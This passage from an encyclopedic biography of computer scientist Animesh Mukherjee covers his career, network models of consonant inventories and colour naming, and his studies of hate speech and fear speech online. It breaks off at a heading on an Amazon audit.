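# Animesh Mukherjee's career, from network models of language to language-model safety

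## Education, posts, honours and research partners

Animesh Mukherjee is an Indian computer scientist and a full professor in the Department of Computer Science and Engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Kharagpur, in West Bengal. He first studied which consonants and vowels tend to occur together in human languages. Around 2018 his main subject became hate speech and bias on online platforms, and since 2024 he has co-written experimental studies of language models that give harmful answers.

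In Mukherjee's early research, a network is a set of items (nodes) and the links between them, used to study the structure of a system. A large language model is a neural network that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text one piece, or token, at a time. Safety alignment means changing such a model, or how it produces text, so that it does not give harmful answers.

On his homepage, Mukherjee calls his field "content governance" and divides it into moderation, dissemination and maintenance. Moderation is the analysis, detection and reduction of harmful content. Dissemination includes questions of fairness, for instance in online shops and in face and speech recognition. Maintenance concerns the quality of Wikipedia articles and of large software systems such as Ubuntu, a free operating system. In December 2025, the description still did not list language-model safety as a separate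 area, although the list of new papers beneath it already included one on weaknesses in the models' safeguards.

### Training and posts

Mukherjee earned a BTech with honours in computer science from the Haldia Institute of Technology in 2003, ranking first. He then earned an MTech (2005) and a PhD (2009) at IIT Kharagpur, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*, which he seems to have last updated in 2023. His earliest publications, which have little to do with networks, include work on computer aids for people with neuro-motor disorders. With Anupam Basu, a professor at Kharagpur, and others, he designed an on-screen keyboard that predicts what the user wants to type, as a learning aid (2005), and later a virtual mouse (2008).

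His two doctoral supervisors were Basu and Niloy Ganguly, who was head of the department by late 2025. Ganguly's list of students, IIT Kharagpur's *PhD. Students*, gives Mukherjee's graduation date as December 2009 and his thesis topic as how the sound inventories of languages organise themselves. From 2009 to 2011 he was a postdoctoral researcher at the ISI Foundation, a research institute in Turin, where he joined the physicist Vittorio Loreto's group and simulated how speakers come to share names for things. Those two years were his only long absence from Kharagpur since his master's degree.

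The date of his return to Kharagpur is the least certain. The Indian National Academy of Engineering's *Recipients of Young Engineer Award* lists him as an assistant professor there for his 2012 award, so he must have joined the faculty in 2011 or 2012. According to VIDWAN's *Animesh Mukherjee*, his entry in a national database of Indian researchers, he was associate professor from February 2016 to December 2022 and has been professor since then.

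The older title still appears in several places, including the top of Mukherjee's CV. The CV lists a lecture from 2023 and papers for that year's conferences, so he probably added the new items without updating the heading. His homepage gave his title as "Full Professor" by April 2024.

### Honours

Nearly all of Mukherjee's honours date from before he turned to language models, so they recognise his research on networks and platforms. Microsoft Research gave him a PhD fellowship in 2006. In 2012 he received INAE's Young Engineer Award, which was for engineers aged 35 or younger with outstanding achievements and further promise. INAE suspended the award in 2022, when the Indian government told the academy to discontinue all its awards. The academy listed Mukherjee's field as social networks, social media, the web as a virtual laboratory and the dynamics of human language, which is about halfway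 between his first subject and his second. In 2014 the Indian National Science Academy (INSA) gave him its Young Scientist medal.

The CV and the homepage give different dates for some of Mukherjee's later honours, mostly because the CV lists when he won them and the homepage when he held them. He held the Simons Associateship of the International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP) in Trieste, which lets scientists from developing countries make repeated research visits there, from 2014 to 2017. The CV lists this award under 2013 in one place and 2014 in another. In 2017 he won the Humboldt fellowship for experienced researchers, which he held from 2018 to 2022. Germany's Alexander von Humboldt Foundation gives this fellowship to support established scholars from abroad during research stays in Germany.

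Mukherjee held the A K Singh Chair, a named professorship funded by the IIT Foundation in the United States. He dates it to 2020 in his CV but lists it from 2018 to 2022 on his homepage, the same years as his Humboldt fellowship. Perhaps 2020 was a renewal, or one of the two entries is a mistake.

In 2022 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society of computer scientists, made him a Distinguished Member, a grade for members with long professional experience and significant contributions to computing. Conference juries have also honoured his papers, including a 2019 paper on the spread of hate speech and a 2021 paper on finding hateful users.

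Mukherjee's latest honour, a fellowship of the engineering academy, ranks well above the young engineers' award it gave him earlier. He is one of eight people in computer engineering and information technology whom the academy elected with effect from 1 November 2025 (INAE, 2025). Across all branches of engineering, it elected 46 fellows that year, and five more from abroad.

### Collaborators and funders

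Mukherjee's CV describes his collaborations in unusual detail and explains how most of them began. The table below follows the CV where possible. Ganguly and Pawan Goyal, a colleague at Kharagpur who works on natural language processing, appear in the CV only as co-authors, and the CV gives no starting year for Sanjukta Bhowmick. For these three, the table uses the date of the first joint paper. It lists institutions as of about 2023.

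| Person | Institution | Start | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niloy Ganguly | IIT Kharagpur | 2006 | Networks of speech sounds; communities in networks; how things spread through them |
| Monojit Choudhury | Microsoft Research India | 2006 | Language evolution and change; words that one language borrows from another |
| Vittorio Loreto | Sapienza University, Rome | 2009 | How names and categories arise among speakers |
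| Chris Biemann | University of Hamburg | 2013 (formally) | Changes in word meaning; later, hate speech |
| Sanjukta Bhowmick | University of North Texas | 2013 | Communities in networks; networks with noisy or missing data |
| Matteo Marsili | ICTP, Trieste | 2014 | Methods for clustering data; peer review in science |
| Pawan Goyal | IIT Kharagpur | 2014 | Scientific citations; word meaning; hate speech |
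| Krishna Gummadi | Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, Germany | 2018 | Fairness of recommendations in online shops |
| Kiran Garimella | Rutgers University | 2019 | Fear speech in Indian WhatsApp groups |

Mukherjee began working with Gummadi and Garimella when he took up platform research, and with Loreto and Marsili during the years when he published often in physics journals. His work with Goyal and Biemann spans both periods. Biemann had already written with Mukherjee in 2008 and 2009, before a German-Indian faculty exchange programme formalised their partnership in 2013. At first they compared texts from different periods to find words whose meaning had shifted. Mukherjee then used the Humboldt fellowship to work with Biemann in Hamburg, and one result was a 2021 dataset of hate speech with explanations. Two Hamburg researchers, Seid Muhie Yimam and Robert Geislinger, spent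 October 2025 in Kharagpur on Mukherjee's project to build multilingual models against online hate, according to the IIT Kharagpur department's newsletter, *Udbhabon@KGP* (2025).

Soumen Chakrabarti of IIT Bombay has worked with Mukherjee since 2016 on how new scientific papers draw citations away from older ones. Mukherjee and Scott Hale of Oxford joined the non-profit Meedan's consortium on misinformation and hate speech.

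By far the largest grant in Mukherjee's CV is about $697,000 from India's Ministry of Culture for Gandhipedia, a portal for searching Gandhi's writings and tracing the events and people of his life. Industry funding is smaller, and some of it comes from companies that run the kind of platform he studies. Facebook gave about $30,000 for research on bias in Indian news outlets, and the online shop Flipkart made three gifts totalling roughly $14,500. IIT Kharagpur also lists two projects on language-model safety under his name. Microsoft funds one on safety alignment, and the Anusandhan National Research Foundation, a government body, funds one on attacks that exploit a model's reasoning.

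### Doctoral students

Mukherjee counted seven PhD graduates in his CV. He did not name them, but he gave their destinations as faculty posts at IIT Delhi, IIT Gandhinagar and the Indian Institute of Science Education and Research in Bhopal, and postdoctoral posts at MIT, RWTH Aachen and TU Darmstadt. Ganguly's list includes the names of two students whom Mukherjee co-supervised, and Goyal's list, IIT Kharagpur's *Current Students*, includes three more among its graduates.

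- Tanmoy Chakraborty (2015, with Ganguly) wrote a thesis on communities in large networks, which won INAE's prize for the best dissertation, and went to the University of Maryland as a postdoctoral fellow.
- Sandipan Sikdar (2018, with Ganguly) worked on temporal networks, in which links appear and disappear over time. He moved to RWTH Aachen and then to a junior professorship at Leibniz University Hannover.
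- Mayank Singh (with Goyal), whose papers with Mukherjee are largely about scientific citations, is on the faculty of IIT Gandhinagar.
- Binny Mathew (with Goyal) was first author of many of the early papers on hate speech.
- Souvic Chakraborty (with Goyal) held a research fellowship from the company Tata Consultancy Services and studied, among other things, the balance of Indian news coverage.

Mukherjee and Saptarshi Ghosh, of the same department, supervised Abhisek Dash. Dash finished in February 2023 with a thesis on bias and fairness in online shops' search and recommendation systems.

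The total is probably higher than seven by now, since Mithun Das, Punyajoy Saha and Somnath Banerjee, who were doctoral students during the years of the hate-speech studies, are no longer among the twelve current students listed on his IIT Kharagpur page. Of those twelve, Sayan Layek works on AI safety, Sagnik Basu on the safety of models that handle images as well as text, and Subham Adhikary on hallucination (a model's false statements) and sycophancy (its habit of agreeing with the user). Others continue his earlier research, with theses on counterspeech (replies that argue against hateful posts), fair search results and Gandhipedia.

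### The research groups

Mukherjee belongs to the Complex Networks Research Group (CNeRG) at Kharagpur, as does Bivas Mitra, another of Ganguly's former students, who is now on the Kharagpur faculty. On IIT Kharagpur's *Team Members* page, which lists Tanmoy Chakraborty and Mayank Singh, doctoral students say the group aims to combine graph theory (the mathematics of nodes and links) with the study of complex networks to understand how large systems change.

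Hate-Alert is a team within CNeRG, with Mukherjee and Goyal as its principal investigators. "Alert" is a forced acronym for an analysis, detection and countering system, as the team explains on the page where it shares its trained models under the name Hate-speech-CNERG. The team says on its website that it aims to bring civility to online conversations. It studies how hate speech spreads on platforms such as Twitter, Facebook and Gab, builds programs that detect it in several languages, and looks for ways to discourage it other than deletion. Much of the detection work concerns Hindi, Bengali, Urdu and other South Asian languages.

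The team has also given tutorials on the subject at three international conferences between 2021 and 2023, and in 2021 it gave the opening talk at a Stanford Internet Observatory workshop on incitement to violence in encrypted messaging. Its website lists Biemann and Garimella alongside the Kharagpur members. It also lists Banerjee, still as a doctoral student. Banerjee later co-wrote the papers on the group's language-model safety experiments.

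## Network models of language and communities, 2006 to 2016

People can produce a huge variety of speech sounds, but each language uses only a small set of them, and these sets are very similar across languages. Almost all languages have the consonants /m/ and /k/, and a language with only three vowels usually has /i/, /a/ and /u/. In his doctoral thesis, *Self-Organization of Speech Sound Inventories in the Framework of Complex Networks* (2009), Mukherjee asked where these similarities come from.

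Mukherjee first worked on the question as a sideline. His official topic in 2005 was how people interact with computers, but Monojit Choudhury had already interested him in language, and Niloy Ganguly then introduced them both to network theory. Mukherjee eventually admitted to Ganguly that he had made little progress on his official thesis, and asked for three months to work on sounds full time.

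Linguists could already explain vowel systems well by assuming that vowels need to sound as different as possible so that listeners can tell them apart. Simulations based on this principle produce vowel sets close to the real ones, but the principle fails for consonants. The phonetician John Ohala pointed out that seven consonants chosen purely for contrast would include something like a click, an ejective (a consonant made with a burst of air from above the closed vocal cords) and five others just as unlike one another. Real languages with few consonants, such as the Polynesian ones, have nothing so exotic. Ease of pronunciation must matter too, and a simulation that includes it needs many more parameters. Mukherjee therefore started from the statistics of which languages have which consonants.

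### Two networks of consonants

Mukherjee took his data from a University of California database of 317 languages, which have 541 different consonants between them. The compilers had included at most one language from each small family so that closely related languages would not dominate.

Mukherjee built two networks. The first, PlaNet, links each language to its consonants, with 7,022 links in total, or about 22 per language. The second, PhoNet, links any two consonants that occur together in at least one language, and weights each link by the number of languages that have both. For example, /k/ occurs in 283 languages and /kʷ/, a /k/ with rounded lips, in 39. Since 38 languages have both, their link has a weight of 38. PhoNet has 30,412 links, about a fifth of all possible pairs.

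Most languages have between 10 and 30 consonants, but the number of languages that use a given consonant varies far more. A few consonants occur in most languages, and a great many occur in only a handful. In *Self-organization of the Sound Inventories* (2006), Mukherjee, Choudhury and colleagues described this distribution as a power law. The share of consonants that occur in at least k languages was roughly proportional to k^−0.71, so each doubling of k cut the share by about 39%. The 22 most common consonants did not fit the power law, because the curve drops much faster there.

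### The growth rule

To explain the uneven pattern, the group borrowed a rule called preferential attachment, in which new links tend to go to nodes that already have many. Simulated languages enter the network one at a time, and each chooses as many consonants as its real counterpart has. In the thesis, the chance that a language chooses consonant i is

Pr(i) = (γkᵢ + 1) / Σⱼ(γkⱼ + 1)

where kᵢ is the number of languages that already have the consonant, and the sum runs over all consonants that the new language has not yet chosen. The parameter γ sets the strength of the preference. At γ = 0 all consonants have the same chance, and at very high values almost every choice goes to a consonant already in use.

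Suppose there are only four consonants, a new language takes two of them, and γ is 14, the value that fitted the real data best.

| Consonant | Languages that have it | Weight (14k + 1) | Chance at first choice | Chance at second choice, if the first was /m/ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| /m/ | 3 | 43 | 49% | – |
| /k/ | 2 | 29 | 33% | 64% |
| /b/ | 1 | 15 | 17% | 33% |
| /q/ | 0 | 1 | 1% | 2% |

After this step /m/ has four languages and a weight of 57, so the next language is even more likely to choose it.

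Mukherjee ran the simulation 100 times with the full set of languages and consonants. On average, the simulated curve differed from the real one by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without any preference, the difference was 0.35. The 2006 version of the rule, which raises k to the power 1.44 and adds 0.5, came within 0.01 of the real curve.

### What the fit shows

The fit shows that a very simple process can produce the uneven pattern, but it is much weaker evidence that languages really acquired their consonants this way. The simulation takes the number of consonants in each language from the data, so it doesn't explain those numbers. It also adds the languages in order, from the fewest consonants to the most. Languages did not arise in that order historically, but it fitted better than a random or descending order.

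The rule at first failed a harder test, predicting which consonants occur together. *Modeling the Structure and Dynamics of the Consonant Inventories* (Mukherjee, Choudhury and colleagues, 2008) compared four versions of the rule. The first, which had matched PlaNet to within 0.01, missed the corresponding curve for PhoNet by 0.45. It also produced too little clustering, the tendency of two consonants that each occur with a third to occur with each other.

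The second version made a language more likely to gain consonants that had already appeared alongside its first one. This fixed both faults, but the resulting consonant sets still differed from real ones in their phonetic features, such as voicing or the use of the lips. Real languages tend to reuse a few features in many combinations, which linguists call feature economy. For instance, a language with /p/, /b/ and /t/ is more likely than average to have /d/.

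The group measured this with feature entropy, where a lower value means greater economy. If a share p of a language's consonants has a certain feature, that feature contributes −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), and the total over all features is the entropy. For example, the features could be voiced, made with the lips, made at the teeth, plosive (made by blocking the air and releasing it) and nasal. The set /p, b, t, d/ splits evenly on the first three and not at all on the other two, so its entropy is 3. Replacing /d/ with /m/ raises the entropy to about 4.2, because the set now needs the nasal feature for a single consonant.

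| Version | What it adds | Error, PlaNet | Error, PhoNet | Clustering (real value 0.89) | Error, feature entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preferential attachment | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 3.40 |
| 2 | Preference for consonants that already occur together | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 3.00 |
| 3 | Preference for similar features, in place of version 2's addition | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.84 | 2.10 |
| 4 | Version 3, started from 30 real languages | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.93 |

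Versions 2 and 3 match the two networks about equally well, though they make different assumptions about how selection works in a language. Only the comparison of features favours version 3. Version 4 matches the features much better, but it starts with about a tenth of the real answer.

The thesis also suggests a cause, that common consonants have more speakers to pass them on. Its reasoning is that if /k/ has more speakers than /g/, and all speakers have equally many children, the /k/ speakers should far outnumber the others after enough generations. But equal family sizes would keep each group's share the same, so this explains at most why a common sound stays common. If 60 speakers of /k/ and 40 of /g/ have two children each, the next generation has 120 and 80, which widens the gap but leaves the share of /k/ at 60%.

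The 2008 paper offers another possibility. Babbling infants prefer certain consonants, roughly in order of how common these are across languages, perhaps because they are easier to say or hear. /m/ could then be common because it is easy, even if no language favours it for its popularity. A simulation that gave each consonant a suitable fixed score for ease could produce the same curve.

Common ancestry also plays a part. When Mukherjee fitted γ separately to five large language families, he got values from 18.0 for Indo-European to 33.3 for Austronesian, while randomly chosen groups of languages averaged 14.7. The higher values mean that related languages share more consonants, as one would expect if they inherited them. He also saw lower values in older families, but this link with age is shaky because it rests on only five families, and Indo-European fits only if it is about 8,000 years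 old instead of the 4,000 he first assumed.

Vowels formed similar networks. Small vowel sets seemed to follow the principle of maximum contrast, while larger ones showed feature economy.

### Why the pattern is not a true power law

In 2007 a group including Peruani, Choudhury and Mukherjee worked out mathematically what the growth rule produces, in *Emergence of a non-scaling degree distribution in bipartite networks*. Earlier models of networks with two kinds of nodes, such as films and their actors, let both kinds increase without limit, and preferential attachment then leads to a power law. In PlaNet only the languages increase, while the number of consonants stays fixed. The average number of languages per consonant therefore keeps rising, and the network never reaches the steady state that the earlier derivations assume.

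After many steps the outcome is close to a beta distribution, a family of curves on a limited range. The share of consonants that occur in exactly k of t languages is roughly proportional to

(k/t)^(1/γ − 1) × (1 − k/t)^(η − 1/γ − 1), where η = N/(γμ)

Here N is the number of consonants and μ the average number per language. The curve has four possible shapes, depending on γ:

- At γ = 0 it is a binomial distribution, the familiar hump of pure chance.
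- Between 0 and 1 it is a lopsided hump, which moves to the right as languages join.
- From 1 to N/μ − 1 it falls steadily, with many rare consonants and few common ones.
- Above N/μ − 1 it is U-shaped, because one or a few consonants take nearly all the links.

For the real data, N/μ − 1 is about 23, so the fitted value of 14 gives the steadily falling shape. The formula also explains why the data looked like a power law in 2006. Its first factor is a power law, and its second is close to 1 for rare consonants, so the curve resembles a power law over much of its range. The second factor shrinks towards zero for consonants that occur in nearly every language, since no consonant can occur in more languages than there are. This produces the drop at the end, which the 2006 paper treated as a separate cut-off.

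The figure of 0.71 is a convenient summary of one dataset and should not be taken for a constant of human language. Peruani and colleagues warn that their approximation gets worse at high values of γ, but in the thesis the formula still came within 0.03 of the real curve. The group still reported a power law in the 2008 paper, and described the distribution more vaguely as "well-behaved" only in the thesis.

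### Naming games

Unlike these models, Mukherjee's simulations in Turin include speakers. They build on a method called the naming game. In its simplest form, a population of simulated speakers, called agents, has to agree on a name for an object with nobody in charge. In each round, the computer randomly picks two agents, a speaker and a hearer, and the speaker says a name for the object. If the hearer doesn't know the name, the round fails and the hearer learns it. If the hearer knows it, the round succeeds and both agents forget all their other names for the object.

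Suppose Ana calls an object "bol", Ben calls it "tika", and Carla knows both "bol" and "rem". Ana says "bol" to Ben, who does not know the word. The round fails, but Ben adds "bol" to the names he knows. Later he says "bol" to Carla. She knows it, so Ben drops "tika", Carla drops "rem", and all three now use "bol". In a large population, many names are in use at first, and eventually one replaces the rest.

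Colours are harder, because the spectrum is not already divided into objects. *Modeling the emergence of universality in color naming patterns* (2009) describes a version for colours, the category game, in which agents have to create the categories as well as the names. The speaker sees two or more colours and chooses one to refer to. If the colours fall into the same category, the speaker splits it, and each part keeps the old names and gets a new one. The speaker then says the name of the category containing the chosen colour, and the hearer guesses which colour the speaker means. After a failure, the hearer learns the name. After a success, both agents drop all other names for that category.

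### The order of colour names

Languages seem to acquire their basic colour names in a fairly fixed order, as the anthropologists Brent Berlin and Paul Kay reported in 1969. According to *An Application of Chromatic Prototypes* (2007), the first two are always black and white, followed by red, then yellow and green in either order, then blue, then brown, and finally grey, orange, purple and pink. In *On the origin of the hierarchy of color names* (2012), Loreto, Mukherjee and Tria tried to explain this order with the category game.

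They gave their agents only one fact about human vision, the just noticeable difference, which is the smallest change in wavelength that people can see. It is large at the red end of the spectrum, where fairly different wavelengths look the same, and small around cyan and orange. The agents started with no colour names or categories and saw only hue, without brightness or saturation.

The authors ran the game with populations of 500 and 700 agents and measured how quickly the agents agreed on names in seven regions of the spectrum. Red and a neighbouring magenta-red came first, followed by violet, green/yellow and blue. Orange and cyan came last, in an order that depended on population size. Agents agreed soonest where the just noticeable difference was largest, presumably because they see fewer distinctions there and so have fewer competing names to sort out. Scientific American's *Hierarchy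 of Color Naming Matches the Limits of Our Vision System* (2012) wrongly links the order to the eye's greater sensitivity to red, when red came first in the simulation because the eye is poor at telling its shades apart.

Loreto and colleagues call the match with real languages excellent, which is generous. In *Name that colour*, a largely favourable article, the science writer Philip Ball (2012) raised two discrepancies. The first is violet, which comes early in the simulation but does not appear in Berlin and Kay's order. Even if it is counted as purple, it should be among the last. Loreto and colleagues regard its early appearance as a side effect of reddish hues appearing at both ends of the spectrum. The second is brown, which Berlin and Kay put after blue. Brown is a dark yellow or orange, so a simulation without brightness cannot produce it, and orange has to stand in for it.

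The simulation cannot cover black, white, grey and pink for similar reasons, and it cannot separate green from yellow because they share one region. If violet and cyan are also set aside, the remaining colours are in the right order: red, green/yellow, blue and orange. Four items would fall in the right order by chance once in 24 times, so the result is suggestive but far from conclusive.

It is also unclear how much the conversations contribute. In the paper's own data, the time to agreement falls quite regularly as the just noticeable difference rises, so ranking the seven regions by that difference would give nearly the same list. Ball, however, writes that the order cannot be predicted from vision alone and appears only when the agents play the game. The game does add a reason why poor discrimination should lead to early names.

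Later work on monkeys supports the idea that vision alone is not enough for shared colour categories. Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *The origin of color categories*, tested macaques, which encode colour in the same way as humans, and found no categories that the animals had in common, though one monkey had a category of its own. They concluded that shared categories require something like language. This conclusion fits the general approach of the 2012 study, but the experiment did not test the order of the colour names.

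### Permanence

In his thesis, Mukherjee had also searched PhoNet for communities, groups of nodes with many links among themselves. One community consisted of retroflex consonants, which speakers make with the tongue curled back. After he joined the faculty, he and his doctoral student Tanmoy Chakraborty studied communities for their own sake, in networks of all kinds. Many algorithms could divide a network into communities, but it was hard to tell how firmly each node belonged to its group.

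With Ganguly, Sanjukta Bhowmick and Sriram Srinivasan, they proposed a measure for this in *On the Permanence of Vertices in Network Communities*, which they presented at the data-mining conference KDD in 2014. The permanence of a node v is

Perm(v) = I(v) / (E_max(v) × D(v)) − (1 − c_in(v))

D(v) is the total number of links the node has, and I(v) is the number that stay inside its own community. E_max(v) is the largest number of links it has to any one other community. c_in(v) is the fraction of possible links that exist among its neighbours inside the community. If a node has no links outside its community, its permanence is c_in(v). Permanence reaches its maximum of 1 when the node's neighbours all belong to its community and are all linked to one another. Values near or below zero mean the node is poorly placed.

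Many older measures count all of a node's outside links together, whereas E_max counts only its links to the outside community it is most connected to. For example, suppose a node has six links, four of them inside its community, and five of the six possible links among those four neighbours exist. If its two outside links go to the same community, E_max is 2 and its permanence is 4/(2 × 6) − 1/6, or about 0.17. If they go to two different communities, E_max is 1 and its permanence is 4/(1 × 6) − 1/6, or 0.5. The second score is higher because no single outside community has more than one link to the node.

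Mukherjee and his co-authors tested the measure on artificial and real networks whose true communities were known. They ran several existing algorithms on these networks and checked whether the divisions with the highest average permanence were also the closest to the true communities. Permanence identified the better divisions more reliably than established measures such as modularity, which compares the number of links inside communities with the number expected by chance. It also changed more when they deliberately disturbed the communities. They then wrote an algorithm that searches for the division with the highest permanence, and it recovered the known communities well in networks where these were clearly separate.

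## Measuring hate speech, fear speech and platform bias, 2018 to 2023

In his work on consonant networks and naming games, Mukherjee wrote the rules himself and checked whether the outcome resembled real languages. From about 2018 he worked mainly with records of posts on Twitter, Gab and WhatsApp, and of what Amazon shows its customers. These records capture real behaviour, but nobody can rerun it with one rule changed, so causes are harder to establish. Posts also come without labels, so someone has to decide which are hateful.

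### HateXplain

If many of the abusive posts used to train a hate speech detector contain the word "Muslim" or "gay", the detector may start to flag harmless posts that mention these groups. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) tried to correct this in *HateXplain* by collecting people's reasons for their judgments of posts, as well as the judgments themselves.

HateXplain contains 20,148 English posts, 9,055 from Twitter and 11,093 from Gab, a loosely moderated network. It includes only posts containing words from lists of abusive terms, so it does not show how common hate speech is on either platform. Three paid online workers labeled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and named the groups it targeted. For hateful and offensive posts, workers also highlighted the words that justified the label, usually five or six per post.

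A majority of workers labelled 5,935 posts hateful, 5,480 offensive and 7,814 normal. All three workers disagreed on the other 919, which the team set aside. Overall agreement was 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gab supplied 88% of the hateful posts, so a program trained on the data mostly learns how Gab users express hate.

The team then trained models that give each word an attention weight, which sets how much the word counts towards the verdict. They turned the highlights into target weights and penalised a model for departing from them. If x is the share of workers who highlighted a word, its target weight is

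exp(x/τ) / Σ exp(x/τ)

where the sum runs over all words in the post. Suppose a post has five words, and two of three workers highlighted the third word and all three the fourth. At τ = 1 the target weights are 13%, 13%, 25%, 35% and 13%, which is only a mild preference. At τ = 0.2 the fourth word gets 83% and the third 16%, and the rest hardly count.

To measure bias, the team classed hateful and offensive posts as toxic. They estimated how often a model rates a random toxic post as more toxic than a random normal one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. They did this in three ways for each of ten groups, such as women, Muslims and refugees, and averaged the ten results, giving extra weight to the worst results. The table shows the effect on BERT, an early language model from Google, and on an older recurrent network, which reads a post word by word.

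| Model | Accuracy | Both posts mention the group | Only the normal post mentions it | Only the toxic post mentions it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 62.1% | 0.653 | 0.662 | 0.668 |
| The same, trained on reasons | 62.9% | 0.691 | 0.636 | 0.674 |
| BERT | 69.0% | 0.762 | 0.709 | 0.757 |
| The same, trained on reasons | 69.8% | 0.807 | 0.745 | 0.763 |

The gain in accuracy is tiny, about 15 posts in a test set of some 1,900. For BERT, the improvement in bias is larger, especially where both posts mention the group. Mathew and colleagues report that training on reasons reduced bias on every measure, but the recurrent network got worse on the measure of false alarms about harmless posts, the fault they had set out to fix.

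It is also unclear whether BERT improved by adopting the workers' reasons. After the training, a score measuring overlap between the words BERT weighted most and the words the workers had highlighted fell from 0.50 to 0.41. The recurrent network's score rose from 0.37 to 0.51.

The labels themselves have since been criticised. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a new model's predictions differed from the dataset's labels on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers with experience in hate-speech detection reviewed these posts and found problems with 335, or 17% of the whole test set. Some posts labelled normal contained derogatory language about a group, and some labelled hateful had no clear target. They reviewed only posts where the model and the label differed, where wrong labels are most likely, and did not count errors that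 the model shared. Still, if even half of their objections are right, a difference of 0.8 points in accuracy means very little. Researchers still use the dataset, for instance in *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026).

### Fear speech on WhatsApp

Hate speech attacks or demeans people for belonging to a group, while fear speech tries to make readers afraid of the group, often without abusive words. The human-rights scholar Antoine Buyse had defined fear speech as expression meant to instil existential fear of an ethnic or religious group. Saha, Garimella and colleagues (2021) used his definition to study messages about Muslims in India in *Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate*. One message in their data claims that Iran broke away from India in 1378 to become an Islamic nation, warns that three Indian states are about to follow, and asks readers to pass it on.

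The team joined more than 5,000 public WhatsApp groups about Indian politics and collected 2.7 million text messages between August 2018 and August 2019, which included a general election. They kept the Hindi and English messages, removed spam, and searched the rest for words referring to Muslims. Three trained students judged each of 4,782 different messages, and at least two found fear speech in 1,142 of them, though the students' agreement score was only 0.36. Counting near-copies of these messages brought the totals to 7,845 posts with fear speech and 19,107 without.

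Those totals work out at about 6.9 copies of each fear-speech message and 5.2 copies of each of the other messages. Fear speech also reached more groups, came from more users and stayed in circulation longer. The comparison is with other messages about Muslims, such as news and quotations from the Quran, not with hate speech. About 10% of the people who posted fear speech sent around 90% of it.

Clarion India reported in a headline that one in three WhatsApp posts in India stoke hate and fear of Muslims, and Mukherjee lists the article among the press coverage in his CV. The study does not support this claim. Fear speech made up 29% of the labelled posts, but the team had selected those posts from political groups because they mentioned Muslims. The true share is unknown because WhatsApp does not give researchers access to a representative sample.

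Fear speech was hard to detect automatically. The team's best classifier was right about half the time when it flagged a message. Perspective, a widely used tool for scoring toxicity, gave fear speech an average score of 0.48, compared with 0.57 for hateful posts about Muslims from another dataset.

The team also used Facebook advertisements to survey members of the WhatsApp groups, and 119 people answered. Those who had posted fear speech or belonged to groups where it appeared seemed more inclined to believe it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The published percentages are consistent with a comparison group of only 19 people.

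### Fear speech against hate speech on Gab

Two years later, Saha, Garimella and colleagues compared fear speech directly with hate speech in *On the rise of fear speech in online social media*. They used posts from Gab between October 2016 and mid-2018 and widened the definition to fear of any group defined by race, religion, sexual orientation, disability or gender. Trained students and paid workers labelled about 10,000 posts, roughly 1,800 as fear speech and 4,000 as hate speech, and a post could be both. A classifier trained on these posts found about 400,000 more cases of fear speech and 700,000 of hate speech. In a manual check, just over 70% of its labels were right.

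The team compared 479 people who posted a great deal of fear speech with 483 who posted a great deal of hate speech, leaving out anyone who did both. In the table, "ordinary users" are people whose posts contained neither, according to the classifier.

| Measure | Fear speech | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Average reposts per post | 5 | 3 |
| Share of reposts that came from ordinary users | 6% | 3% |
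| Ordinary users among the heavy posters' followers | 21% | 18% |
| Average months for heavy posters to reach the centre of the network | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Average reposts by ordinary users who followed both kinds of poster | 1.10 | 0.28 |

The heavy posters of fear speech also had more followers, but only 4% of their 2.6 million posts contained any fear speech, so people may have followed them for their other posts. Classifier errors are a smaller concern for the repost figures. The average post on Gab got about two reposts, so mislabelled ordinary posts should lower both averages.

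The last row of the table is the most convincing because it accounts for how much of each kind of speech users saw. It covers 179 active users who followed at least one heavy poster of fear speech and at least one of hate speech. They received somewhat less fear speech than hate speech, yet reposted about four times as much of it, with roughly 200 reposts against 50. In a separate test, 246 paid judges saw 100 pairs of posts, and the majority found the fear speech more believable in 69 of them.

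The team also ran the classifier on posts from Twitter and Facebook. It marked about 400,000 of 4.1 million tweets (roughly 10%) as fear speech and only 31,000 as hate speech. Saha and colleagues take this as a sign that Twitter was removing hate speech but missing fear speech, which is plausible. But the 10% is not an estimate for Twitter as a whole, because they collected the tweets by searching for typical topics of fear speech and trained the classifier on Gab.

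### Does fear speech cause violence?

Saha and colleagues write in the abstract of the 2023 study that fear speech often pushes communities towards physical conflict, but neither of the two studies measured violence. Their evidence includes the gunmen of Pittsburgh and Christchurch, who wrote about invasion and replacement before attacking. These examples leave out the many people who read or wrote the same things and attacked nobody.

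The 2023 study also cites psychological experiments in which thoughts of death made people more favourable to a charismatic leader or to a suicide bomber. Such experiments can establish a cause because the researchers choose who is prompted to think about death. However, they measured opinion, not violence or the effect of social-media posts.

Observing platforms has the opposite weakness, because it can't easily separate cause from coincidence. Suppose fear speech about Muslims rises in a state on Monday and a mob attacks a mosque on Tuesday. The posts may have incited the mob, or a murder on Sunday may have led to both. Offline events also influence what people post. *Offline events and online hate* reports that sharp rises in online hate tend to follow highly charged events offline.

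Schutte, Karell and Barrett (2025), in *Online speech and communal conflict*, went further than Mukherjee's group by matching posts on Koo, an Indian social network popular with Hindu nationalists, with 99 recorded attacks on Muslims and Christians in ten Indian states. They tracked the devotional slogan "Jai Shri Ram" (glory to Lord Ram), which some attackers have used as a battle cry, and references to Kabir, a saint associated with religious harmony. More attacks followed the next day when the slogan made up a larger share of activity on Koo, and fewer when references to Kabir were more common.

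Schutte and colleagues found no such link for posts about cricket, and the link with the slogan disappeared during internet outages, which makes a common cause less likely. But they say that an observational study cannot prove causation. Their result supports the general idea that non-abusive posts can affect events offline, but it does not test the claim about fear speech, because the slogan is not fear speech.

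### The Amazon audit

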